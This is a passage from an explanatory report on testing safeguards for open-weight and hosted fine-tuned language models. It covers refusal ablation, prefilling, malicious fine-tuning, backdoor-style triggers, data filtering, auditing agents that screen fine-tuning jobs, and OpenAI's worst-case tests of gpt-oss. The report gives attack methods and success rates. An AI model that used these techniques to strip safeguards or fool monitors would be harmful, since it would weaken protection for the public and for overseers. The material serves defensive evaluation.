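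Even this result for TAR may be fragile. In a later experiment in the same paper, also using BeaverTails and the same base model, ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the earlier experiment. This suggests the result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the defence or ran the test.

Prefilling had a modest effect on the 8-billion-weight models and a larger effect on smaller ones. For the 3-billion-weight model with SEAM, it raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 3% to 20%. Ablation alone reached 41% and the two together reached 80%, so testing attacks one at a time would have missed about half of the vulnerability.

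A second 2026 study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (International Conference on Machine Learning), found the same weakness in a more varied group of models. It covered Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct (whose developers had built safety into pretraining) and a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. Ablation substantially increased harmful replies, as did malicious system prompts combined with prefilling. The study recommends safeguards and pre-release tests at the level of prompts, internal activations and weights.

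Kuo and colleagues also propose a repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It works much like TAR, except that the simulated attack is ablation. At each training step, ART finds the layer where ablation does the most damage, ablates a copy of the model there, and trains the model so that the ablated copy still finds harmful text improbable. The researchers tried ART alone and on top of other defences:

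| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails | Fine-tuning attack succeeds | Ablation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against ablation but did nothing by itself against fine-tuning. Even with the combination, attackers using ablation succeeded on two thirds of requests. On a small Gemma model, ART also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and conclude that robust open-weight safety will require removing harmful knowledge, because attackers can otherwise find another way to reach it.

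### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested a more direct approach, which was to train models that had never read the material. They chose biology, and filtered documents in two stages:

1. A computer searches every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents.
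2. A small language model reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain hazardous knowledge. Documents above a threshold are removed.

The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the main pretraining data with the word list alone. They used the second stage in only one version of the model, on the more specialised data at the end of training.

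The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on biological texts for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. According to the paper, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with circuit breakers. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text didn't restore the hazardous knowledge either.

The resistance is impressive by the field's standards, but an attacker could afford a longer attack. The full attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so at an illustrative $4 per processor-hour it would cost 17 × 2 × $4 = $136. Good data could be a greater obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues trained on WMDP's collection of 24,453 documents, and building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. An attacker seeking real weapons knowledge might need rarer material, though the researchers say the effect of data quality on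 the attack is not well understood.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score far above the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that didn't show the options side by side.

The main uncertainty is whether other researchers can break these models. O'Brien's team ran the attacks itself and acknowledges that different attacks would probably recover more. TamperBench doesn't cover filtering. Casper and colleagues discuss the result favourably, but their paper shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, so it isn't an independent check. They also cite an outside study in which a form of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so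 it is hard to explain why one filter worked and another didn't.

### Suppressing an ability or never teaching it

A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, suggests why filtering might last longer. It found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place, so further fine-tuning can bring them back with little data. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

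That advantage seems to apply only to knowledge. A model doesn't need specialist facts to write abuse or try to comply with a harmful request. In two other studies, models trained on data with toxic or harmful content removed were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

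Filtering also does not stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant paper's abstract. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models prevented this, but fine-tuning removed that protection. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

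How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper could often read it without the model. That is fair for simple facts, but a capable model could also explain the paper, connect it to others and correct the user's mistakes. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, so a model without the background knowledge might also search less well. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

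Filtering may also remove useful knowledge. The word list alone discarded 9.36% of the documents in the final stage of training. Adding the filter's second stage reduced this to 4.96%, because nearly half of the documents flagged by the word list were judged acceptable. The filtered models showed no clear loss on general tests, which included school and college biology, but those tests don't measure whether a model could help a vaccine researcher. The overlap between useful and harmful knowledge could be much greater in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

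Another safeguard, training a model on false information, worked poorly. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the biology documents with errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test, perhaps because the models still learned from the false documents how such answers usually sound.

A failed filter is also expensive to correct, because the developer may discover the mistake only after a long training run and have to start again. Circuit breakers, by contrast, can be added to a finished model. For a developer that can afford it, the best-supported choice so far is to filter narrow fields of dangerous knowledge out of the training data and add other safeguards afterwards, without relying on those safeguards to survive an attack.

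### A checklist for claims of tamper resistance

- Does the claim concern refusal or knowledge? A model that has lost its refusals may still lack dangerous knowledge, and a model that refuses may have plenty of it.
- How long was the attack? The report should give steps, examples per step and total tokens, along with the cost in money and time.
- Did anyone other than the defence's developers attack it? They can do so much more easily if the defended weights are public.
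- How hard did the testers search for the worst result?
- Were any of the attacks new to the defence? A high score against the attacks used to train it says little about others.
- Did the testers repeat the attack with different random seeds and data orders, and confirm that the software really changed them?
- What happened under ablation, prefilling and hostile system prompts, and when the testers combined attacks?
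- How able is the defended model compared with the original, before any attack?
- Could the model have passed a multiple-choice test by a shortcut, or failed it because of formatting?
- Can the model use dangerous information when the prompt supplies it?
- Does the safeguard survive ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and can honest users still adapt the model to their own work?

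## Testing the defences of a hosted service

Unlike a developer that has published its weights, a provider of hosted fine-tuning can intervene at every stage of a customer's job, from opening the account to withdrawing the finished model. Defences at each stage stop some attacks but also turn away some honest customers, so a test needs to measure both.

### What the providers disclose

OpenAI describes its safety checks in a customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers tuned models briefly in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google describes its practice in its tuning instructions, its abuse-monitoring policy and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. In the table, "not covered" means that the company's documents listed here don't mention the step. The company may still carry it out or describe it elsewhere.

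| Step | OpenAI | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Open only to organisations that have tuned models before; no safety vetting described | Not covered | Not covered |
| Data screening | Announced in 2023, missing from the current guide | Not covered | Not covered |
| Safety examples or limits added in training | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Test of the finished model | 13 categories; pass marks undisclosed | Optional, and the customer designs it | Automated tests; contents undisclosed |
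| Filters on replies | Not covered | Some fixed, others under the customer's control | Classifiers that may cover tuned models |
| Suspension | Not covered | After severe, repeated or unresolved abuse | If the customer does not respond or comply |

The entry for OpenAI's data screening is the least certain. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that it screened training data with its Moderation API, an automatic classifier of harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. Its current guide describes only a test after training. But in 2025 customers on OpenAI's forum were still complaining that their training files had been refused, and one asked why a file had failed after passing the public Moderation API. OpenAI was therefore probably still screening data then, with something stricter than the public tool.

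Amazon's position may also have changed. The sentence about automated tests on tuned models comes from a June 2026 copy of its page. AWS's edition for its European cloud had no such sentence in November, which could reflect a revision or a regional difference. FAR.AI's researchers encountered screening on Amazon's service in 2025, so a gap in the table is weak evidence that a defence is missing.

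### Checks on customers and their data

A provider can ask new customers to prove their identity or describe their plans, and it can restrict fine-tuning to established accounts. OpenAI has in effect restricted fine-tuning this way since May 2026, as it winds its service down. Customer checks do little to stop a first offence by someone with a clean record. They are more useful for making a banned account slow and expensive to replace. The burden falls mostly on small and new organisations, which wait longer and have to hand over more information.

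To test this step alone, a provider can have authorised staff apply as invented companies, some with suspicious plans, and count how many get accounts. It should also record how long genuine applicants wait and how many give up.

Data screening catches openly harmful examples before the provider spends anything on training, but checking examples one at a time can miss harm that emerges only from the dataset as a whole.

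Screening also flags ordinary text. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's Moderation API on HelpSteer, a public dataset for training helpful assistants, and it flagged 10.75% of the examples. When they mixed ten malicious examples with 990 from HelpSteer, the flagged examples included a musing on death but none of the malicious ones. A provider that rejected every file with more than 2% of its examples flagged would have rejected HelpSteer.

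How a provider handles a refused job also affects the cost to honest customers. Microsoft promised in its 2025 documentation for Azure, its cloud platform, to name the types of harm it had found and not to charge for the failed job. Naming the harms helps an honest customer fix the file, but it also gives an attacker some information.

Screening is the cheapest step to test on its own because the tester doesn't have to train a model. The tester submits a set of harmful datasets and a set of honest ones, and reports the share of each that the provider refuses. The honest set should include data from medicine, computer security, crisis support and content moderation, because customers in those fields legitimately need upsetting or dangerous-looking text. If the service deletes suspect examples and trains on the rest, the tester also has to train a model on what remains and measure how harmful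 it is.

### Adding safety examples

A provider can add its own examples of good refusals to every customer's dataset. If these make up a share *m* of the combined data, training reduces

*L* = (1 − *m*) × *L*_customer + *m* × *L*_safety

where each *L* is the model's average error on that set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning is the case *m* = 0.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that training open-weight, instruction-following models on a small set of carefully designed safety examples made them much safer. Too many examples made the models treat harmless requests as dangerous. A customer's technical assistant might then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The models' safety also depended heavily on whether a prompt took the form of an instruction, a question or an opinion, so a test should include all three.

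Nobody was attacking Bianchi's models, so the result is better evidence that safety examples can prevent accidental damage than that they can stop an attacker. An attacker's examples train the model to behave unsafely and may outnumber the safety examples.

Later researchers have tried to get more protection from a small number of safety examples. Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues (2024) borrowed an idea from backdoor attacks. The provider puts a secret phrase in front of its safety examples during training and in front of every conversation afterwards, so that the phrase triggers safe behaviour. This only works if the provider controls how people use the model, as it does on a hosted service.

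Other results suggest that adding safety examples has limits. Souly and colleagues weakened a planted backdoor with about 100 corrective examples, but they knew which behaviour to correct. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover after starting a harmful reply, but fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training. On this evidence, adding safety examples is a sensible precaution against accidents but an unreliable defence against attacks.

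To test it alone, a provider should switch off data screening and train on the same harmful and harmless datasets with several values of *m*, including zero. The test requests should cover harms that the safety examples do not, because otherwise a model that has only learned to refuse those topics could pass. They should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.

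### Protecting the first tokens

Qi and colleagues' other defence changes the training objective so that the opening of a reply is hard to alter. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of the desired reply counts equally. The modified objective gives the token at position *t* the weight

*w*ₜ = 2 / (1 + (*p*_new / *p*_old)^*β*ₜ)

Here *p*_old is the probability that the original model gave the token, *p*_new is the probability that the model gives it now, and *β*ₜ controls how strictly the objective protects that position. When training begins, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the token becomes more probable, its weight falls, faster where *β*ₜ is large. If the token becomes less probable, its weight rises towards 2, which pulls the probability back up.

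Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" one time in a thousand, and an attacker's data has raised this to one in a hundred, a ratio of 10. With *β* = 2, the weight is 2 / (1 + 100) = 0.02, so the attacker's examples have almost stopped affecting that token. With *β* = 0.1, the weight is 2 / (1 + 1.26) = 0.89, so training continues nearly as usual. A provider would use a large *β* for the first few tokens and a small one for the rest.

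This is the protective objective that worked so well on Llama-2, and customers of a hosted service cannot replace it.

The objective probably hurts customers who need to change how replies begin. OpenAI and Google Cloud both recommend fine-tuning for classification, where the whole reply may be a single label of one or two tokens. If the original model rarely produced that label, training has to increase its probability greatly, and the objective limits such increases. The modest losses that Qi and colleagues measured on harmless tasks may therefore understate the problem. A provider's test of honest use should include short labels and fixed formats as well as longer replies.

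*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) takes a related approach, but constrains particular tokens instead of the first few positions. It selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most overall between a chat model and its base version, in this case the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Customers whose tasks need unusual openings might find this less restrictive, unless those tasks also need the constrained tokens.

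To test either constraint, the tester should train a model on each dataset with and without it, again with screening switched off. The tester should also try the full range of settings that customers can change, since a constraint might work at the default learning rate but fail at a higher one.

### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illicit acts. If the model fails too many test cases in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI does not disclose the pass marks, the number of test cases or whether it tests with the customer's own system prompt. No category covers deception or insecure code, so a model like the GPT-4o copy that became less honest after training on insecure code might pass.

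This step can catch accidental damage, which data screening cannot. The burden on honest customers depends heavily on the pass marks. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each of the 13 categories, and the categories were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. When a model fails, the customer has already waited for the whole job to finish. AWS warns that it may also bill Bedrock customers for jobs that fail its tests.

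Google leaves the evaluation of fine-tuned models to its customers, and the example evaluation in Google Cloud's instructions rates fluency. A customer who is attacking the model has no reason to run a safety test instead.

To test the evaluation alone, a provider can bypass the earlier checks, train models with known amounts of damage, and see which ones pass. It should include undamaged models and evaluate each model several times to see how often the verdict changes. OpenAI and Google also let customers use copies saved during training, so the evaluation needs to cover every copy they can use.

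### An agent that investigates the job

A fixed set of test requests is the same for every customer, so it may not contain the wording that makes a particular model misbehave. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that can read the training data first and then decide what to test. The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions and software tools but no extra training. It can:

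- read individual training examples, or get a summary of the whole dataset
- put the same question to the original and tuned models and compare the answers
- run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiment, either as they are or adapted to an attack it suspects
- write and run short programs

The agent uses the tools in any order until it has enough evidence, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider flags the job if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

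The researchers tested the agent on 13 models that they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks, including backdoors and training on insecure code, and had got past the service's existing defences. The other five were trained on harmless data, chosen partly because it might look suspicious. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that the agent flagged at three false-positive rates. The false-positive rate is the share of audits of harmless models that it wrongly flagged.

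| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
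| Ten audits and a supervising agent, using only training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at 1% false positives. With all its tools, the agent caught every attack at least once and could often explain what the attack was meant to do. The test in the first row, which is the closest to an ordinary safety test of a finished model, caught fewer than a fifth of the attacks. Adapting the requests to the training data made the biggest difference.

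The 1% false-positive rate is very uncertain because it comes from one mistake in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if all 100 audits had been independent, one mistake would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Raising the threshold enough to exclude that mistake cuts detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues also set the threshold using the same audits on which they reported the results, which tends to overstate a detector's performance.

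Some of the agent's suspicions about harmless data were also reasonable. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. A dataset of insecure code written for teaching could supply working exploits. The agent was clearly wrong, however, to give high scores to a dataset on proteins and disease, which it mistook for false medical information. Before a test, the provider has to decide whether flagging a customer who accidentally weakens a model counts as a correct detection or a false alarm, because this could change the results considerably.

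Audits are cheap compared with training. An audit that used only the training data and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Audits that use more tools cost more. The supervised version needs ten ordinary audits before the supervisor starts, so it would cost roughly $10 plus the supervisor's own work, adding about a tenth to the average fine-tuning bill.

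A provider could probably improve on these results, because it could give the agent access to the models' internals, which Egler and colleagues did not. But attackers would also adapt, and the researchers expect some to find ways to confuse or distract the agent, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

The number of honest customers affected depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, and uses the agent with all its tools at the 1% setting:

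- attacks caught: 10 × 0.562 = 5.6
- attacks missed: 10 − 5.6 = 4.4
- honest jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- honest jobs flagged for each attack caught: 100 / 5.6 ≈ 18

Only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be malicious. The next table compares this with a looser threshold and with a service that attracts more attackers.

| Invented case | Attacks caught | Honest jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged per attack caught |
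|---|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious jobs, 1% false positives | 5.6 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 malicious jobs, 5% false positives | 6.0 | 500 | 83 |
| 100 malicious jobs, 1% false positives | 56 | 99 | 1.8 |

Loosening the threshold would be a very poor trade-off here. It would flag 400 more legitimate jobs and catch only 0.4 more attacks on average, or about 1,000 legitimate jobs flagged for each extra attack caught.

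With 18 false alarms for every real one, a provider can't reasonably refuse every flagged job automatically, but it can check them again. Spending half an hour on each of the 106 flagged jobs would take a reviewer 53 hours, which is manageable for a business with 10,000 jobs. However, the reviewer might need to read customers' private data, so providers that promise no human access would have to use a second automated audit or ask the customer for an explanation.

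### Filters on replies, suspension and withdrawal

Once a tuned model is running, a provider can filter its replies. The filter can catch harmful text regardless of how the customer trained the model, as long as it recognises the text as harmful. It also blocks some legitimate replies, for instance to novelists or security researchers, and can cut off an answer partway through.

Google has two kinds of filter for its Gemini models. One is always on and blocks child sexual abuse material and certain personal information. The other covers hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. The customer chooses how strict this second filter is, and it is off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. An honest company can use these settings to protect its users, but they do little against a malicious customer, who can leave them off. Google describes the filters for Gemini in general,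 without separate rules for tuned models.

Google's design makes the filters easy to test separately from the model. The service returns a code that distinguishes a blocked reply from one that ended naturally, so the tester can tell whether the filter or the model refused. The tester can send the same requests to one tuned model with the optional filters on and off, then have people read a sample of the blocked replies to count how many were blocked by mistake. Google does not update these optional filters for model versions it has already released, which makes the test easier to repeat.

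AWS uses classifiers to look for harmful content and repeated misuse in prompts and replies, and says it may also do this for models fine-tuned on Bedrock. If the classifiers flag a possible violation, AWS may email the customer for an explanation, and may suspend access if the customer does not answer or comply. An honest company could therefore lose access by missing the email.

Google Cloud follows a similar process but allows human review. If its classifiers detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. It can then contact the customer, and may suspend or close the account if the abuse is severe or continues. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. A test from an ordinary account therefore does not show how quickly Google would notice the same model if an exempt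 customer used it.

Suspension comes after some of the harm, so the provider should mainly measure how long it takes. If a harmful model answers 1,000 requests an hour and the provider suspends the account after two days, the attacker has received 48,000 replies. The provider can test this by running a tuned model from an account that its monitoring staff do not know about, and recording when the first alert appears, when somebody acts on it and when the model stops answering. It should also check that every saved copy has stopped working. It can run busy but legitimate accounts alongside to measure how often it warns or suspends customers by mistake, and how long a wrongly suspended customer waits to regain access.

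### Testing the steps together

Testing each step separately does not show how well the whole service stops attacks, because different steps may catch the same ones. Suppose data screening and the test of the finished model each stop 50 out of 100 attacks when tested alone. Together they could stop as few as 50, if both catch the same attacks, or as many as 100, if they catch entirely different ones.

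A provider should therefore run every attack through the complete service and record which defence, if any, stops it. It can then repeat the test with one defence switched off at a time. If more attacks succeed without the auditing agent, for example, the increase is what the agent adds to the other defences. This may be much less than the agent's detection rate when tested alone.

The same tests also need to include honest jobs, to measure how many the defences wrongly stop. If each of three steps wrongly stops 1% of the honest jobs that reach it, together they stop about 3% (1 − 0.99³), or about 300 of every 10,000. A provider might accept that rate for a powerful model but find it excessive for a weak one.

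The provider also has to repeat the combined test when it changes the base model, because FAR.AI's Gemini results suggest that the same defence can protect one model much better than another.

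## Estimating the worst case before release

No safeguard tested so far reliably withstands a determined attacker, so before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards and how much more it could do after further training.

### Measuring ability instead of refusal

Refusal tests involve sending harmful requests to the version of the model that the developer plans to release. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer first removes the model's refusals and then trains it to be as dangerous as possible in a given field. The developer then compares the model's ability in that field with a danger threshold and with what attackers can already get elsewhere.

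*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. One of the benchmarks, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The safety-trained model scored about 0% because it refused every question, so its score did not measure what it knew. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

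### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 250,000 GPU-hours, or more than 7,000 times the computing in the longest attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. (The budget describes the imagined attacker. The paper does not say what OpenAI's own experiments cost.)

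OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser and trained it on specialist material, with extra training in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind the experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. They blocked websites that gave away the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They did not release the tuned weights.

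### The results in biology

Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned model with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and used jailbreaks and repeated attempts when those models refused. The last row covers four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

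| Test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to look up) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in protocols that are not online) | Lower | Clearly higher |
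| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The tuned model was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. TroubleshootingBench is the most informative test of this because biologists wrote it from procedures they had carried out themselves, and the model could not have found the answers online, even with its browser.

According to the study's abstract, the tuned model underperforms o3. This holds for OpenAI's own tests taken together, but the two models performed about equally on SecureBio's tests.

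OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. To test whether the halving had helped, the team removed refusals from o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and compared it with gpt-oss. gpt-oss was no weaker at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a mild intervention, so this result doesn't contradict the better results that O'Brien and colleagues got by filtering much more strictly.

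### The results in cybersecurity

Malicious training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attack requires several linked steps. No model completed any of them without hints.

Removing refusals explained much of the gain in biology but could not help on the cyber tests, because gpt-oss had never refused them. Browsing hardly helped either. The model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

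An attacker could also just try again. The researchers estimated the benefit by fitting a curve to the results:

share solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If *α* were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would count as only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve implies that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching for flaws in public code on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before finishing.

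### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the release as depending on two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In OpenAI's safety framework, High capability in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. On the second question, the tests showed that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

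OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 or worse. The inference is sensible, but it is not clear that the margin was wide. The month before, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

Comparing a model with other open models measures marginal risk, the risk that its release adds to what is already available. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, whether or not they could do it by other means. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If ten developers in turn each release a model three points better than the best open one, no single release makes a large difference, but open models end up 30 points more capable.

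### How much confidence the test deserves

The outside review was useful but limited. SecureBio helped run the external tests and, along with METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, gave feedback on the research. They did not make the final decision, and the study doesn't describe any outside team doing its own malicious fine-tuning. TAR suggests why that matters, because outsiders found faults in it that its developers had missed despite extensive testing.

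OpenAI's attack involved far more effort than most published attacks on open models and used the company's best training methods, but the team thinks it may have underestimated the worst case. Its datasets were fairly small, and the cyber data had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with simple tools, while other researchers have had better results dividing a task among several cooperating agents. The team also did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which might have helped more than reinforcement learning did.

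Later attackers can also use agent software designed for newer models, or train gpt-oss on a stronger model's answers. A test in August 2025 could not measure the effect of tools that did not exist yet, so its result is better read as a lower estimate of what attackers could eventually do with the weights.

OpenAI trained only gpt-oss to be dangerous and left the other open models as they were. This weakness in the design probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which favours OpenAI's conclusion, but it also means the study did not measure how dangerous the other models could become.

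The comparison models were soon outdated. In July 2026 the UK and US government institutes that test advanced AI (UK AISI and CAISI) examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyber tasks a month earlier, and with the leading closed US models.

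| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. A human expert would need around 20 hours for the same attack. However, the network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a route through it.

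These tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores cannot be compared directly, but they change the estimate of a new model's marginal risk. Because Kimi K3 is available, a new model with the cyber ability of gpt-oss would add almost no risk in late 2026, and a much more dangerous model could now pass the same comparison. Wallace and colleagues warned about this gradual rise in risk.

### What developers and governments tested in 2026

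Google released Gemma 4 in five sizes, the largest with 31 billion weights. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google put the models through the same safety evaluations as Gemini and tested them without safety filters. The models produced very few replies that broke Google's policies. Google says it shares models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks.

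Switching off the filters was the right choice for open weights, but the model kept its trained refusals. The report does not describe a test in which Google removed those refusals or trained the model to be dangerous, so its safety results mostly apply to the model as released. The Irish Times reported that the creator of a popular ablation program told the *Financial Times* he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. His claim does not show that Gemma 4 is dangerous, since a model with 31 billion weights may have little dangerous ability to uncover.

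The government test of Kimi K3 measured ability, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the results may be fairly close to what someone with the weights could achieve without further training. But the institutes did not fine-tune the model, so they did not measure the worst case. Moonshot has since released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed.

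There is no agreed rule for when such testing is necessary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, found that safety practices differed greatly between developers and between countries, with no commonly adopted standards. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reported in August that the US government's voluntary arrangement for testing models before release exempted open-weight ones. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote the same month that the White House was reportedly planning to include open models once they reached the frontier. It also cited an estimate by the UK institute that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

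### The same result can justify different decisions

Suppose a model scores 60 on a scale of dangerous ability after worst-case training, and its developer considers 70 unacceptable. If better attack methods add four points a year, the model reaches the limit after two and a half years. A company that hosts the model can repeat the test every few months, stop customers from tuning the model as its score approaches 70, and withdraw the tuned copies. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for all future improvements in attacks before release. To stay below 70 for five years, the model would have to score no more than 50 at release.

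These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of improvement, but they illustrate why an open-weight developer needs a wider safety margin than a host with the same model. The host can also choose not to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models, as OpenAI seems to have done with the GPT-5 family. However, withdrawing access cannot take back instructions that an attacker has already obtained.

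A staged release can reduce the uncertainty. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open release will usually not want to screen the training data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the model once the weights are public. This approach tolerates some misuse, and it works only if the developer monitors use closely and is prepared to cancel the release.

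A developer could also choose a halfway arrangement that never gives users the complete working model, but for now the practical choice is between hosting and full release. If the developer keeps some layers on its own servers, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Encryption that lets users run a model without reading its weights can so far handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

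### The dispute over release

Researchers at FAR.AI, which ran the 2025 comparison of hosted services, argue that developers should treat any fine-tunable model as if they had released it without safeguards. Their attacks on hosted models are the best argument for this. If a customer can remove a model's refusals so cheaply, a host should find out what a strong model can do without refusals before opening it to fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

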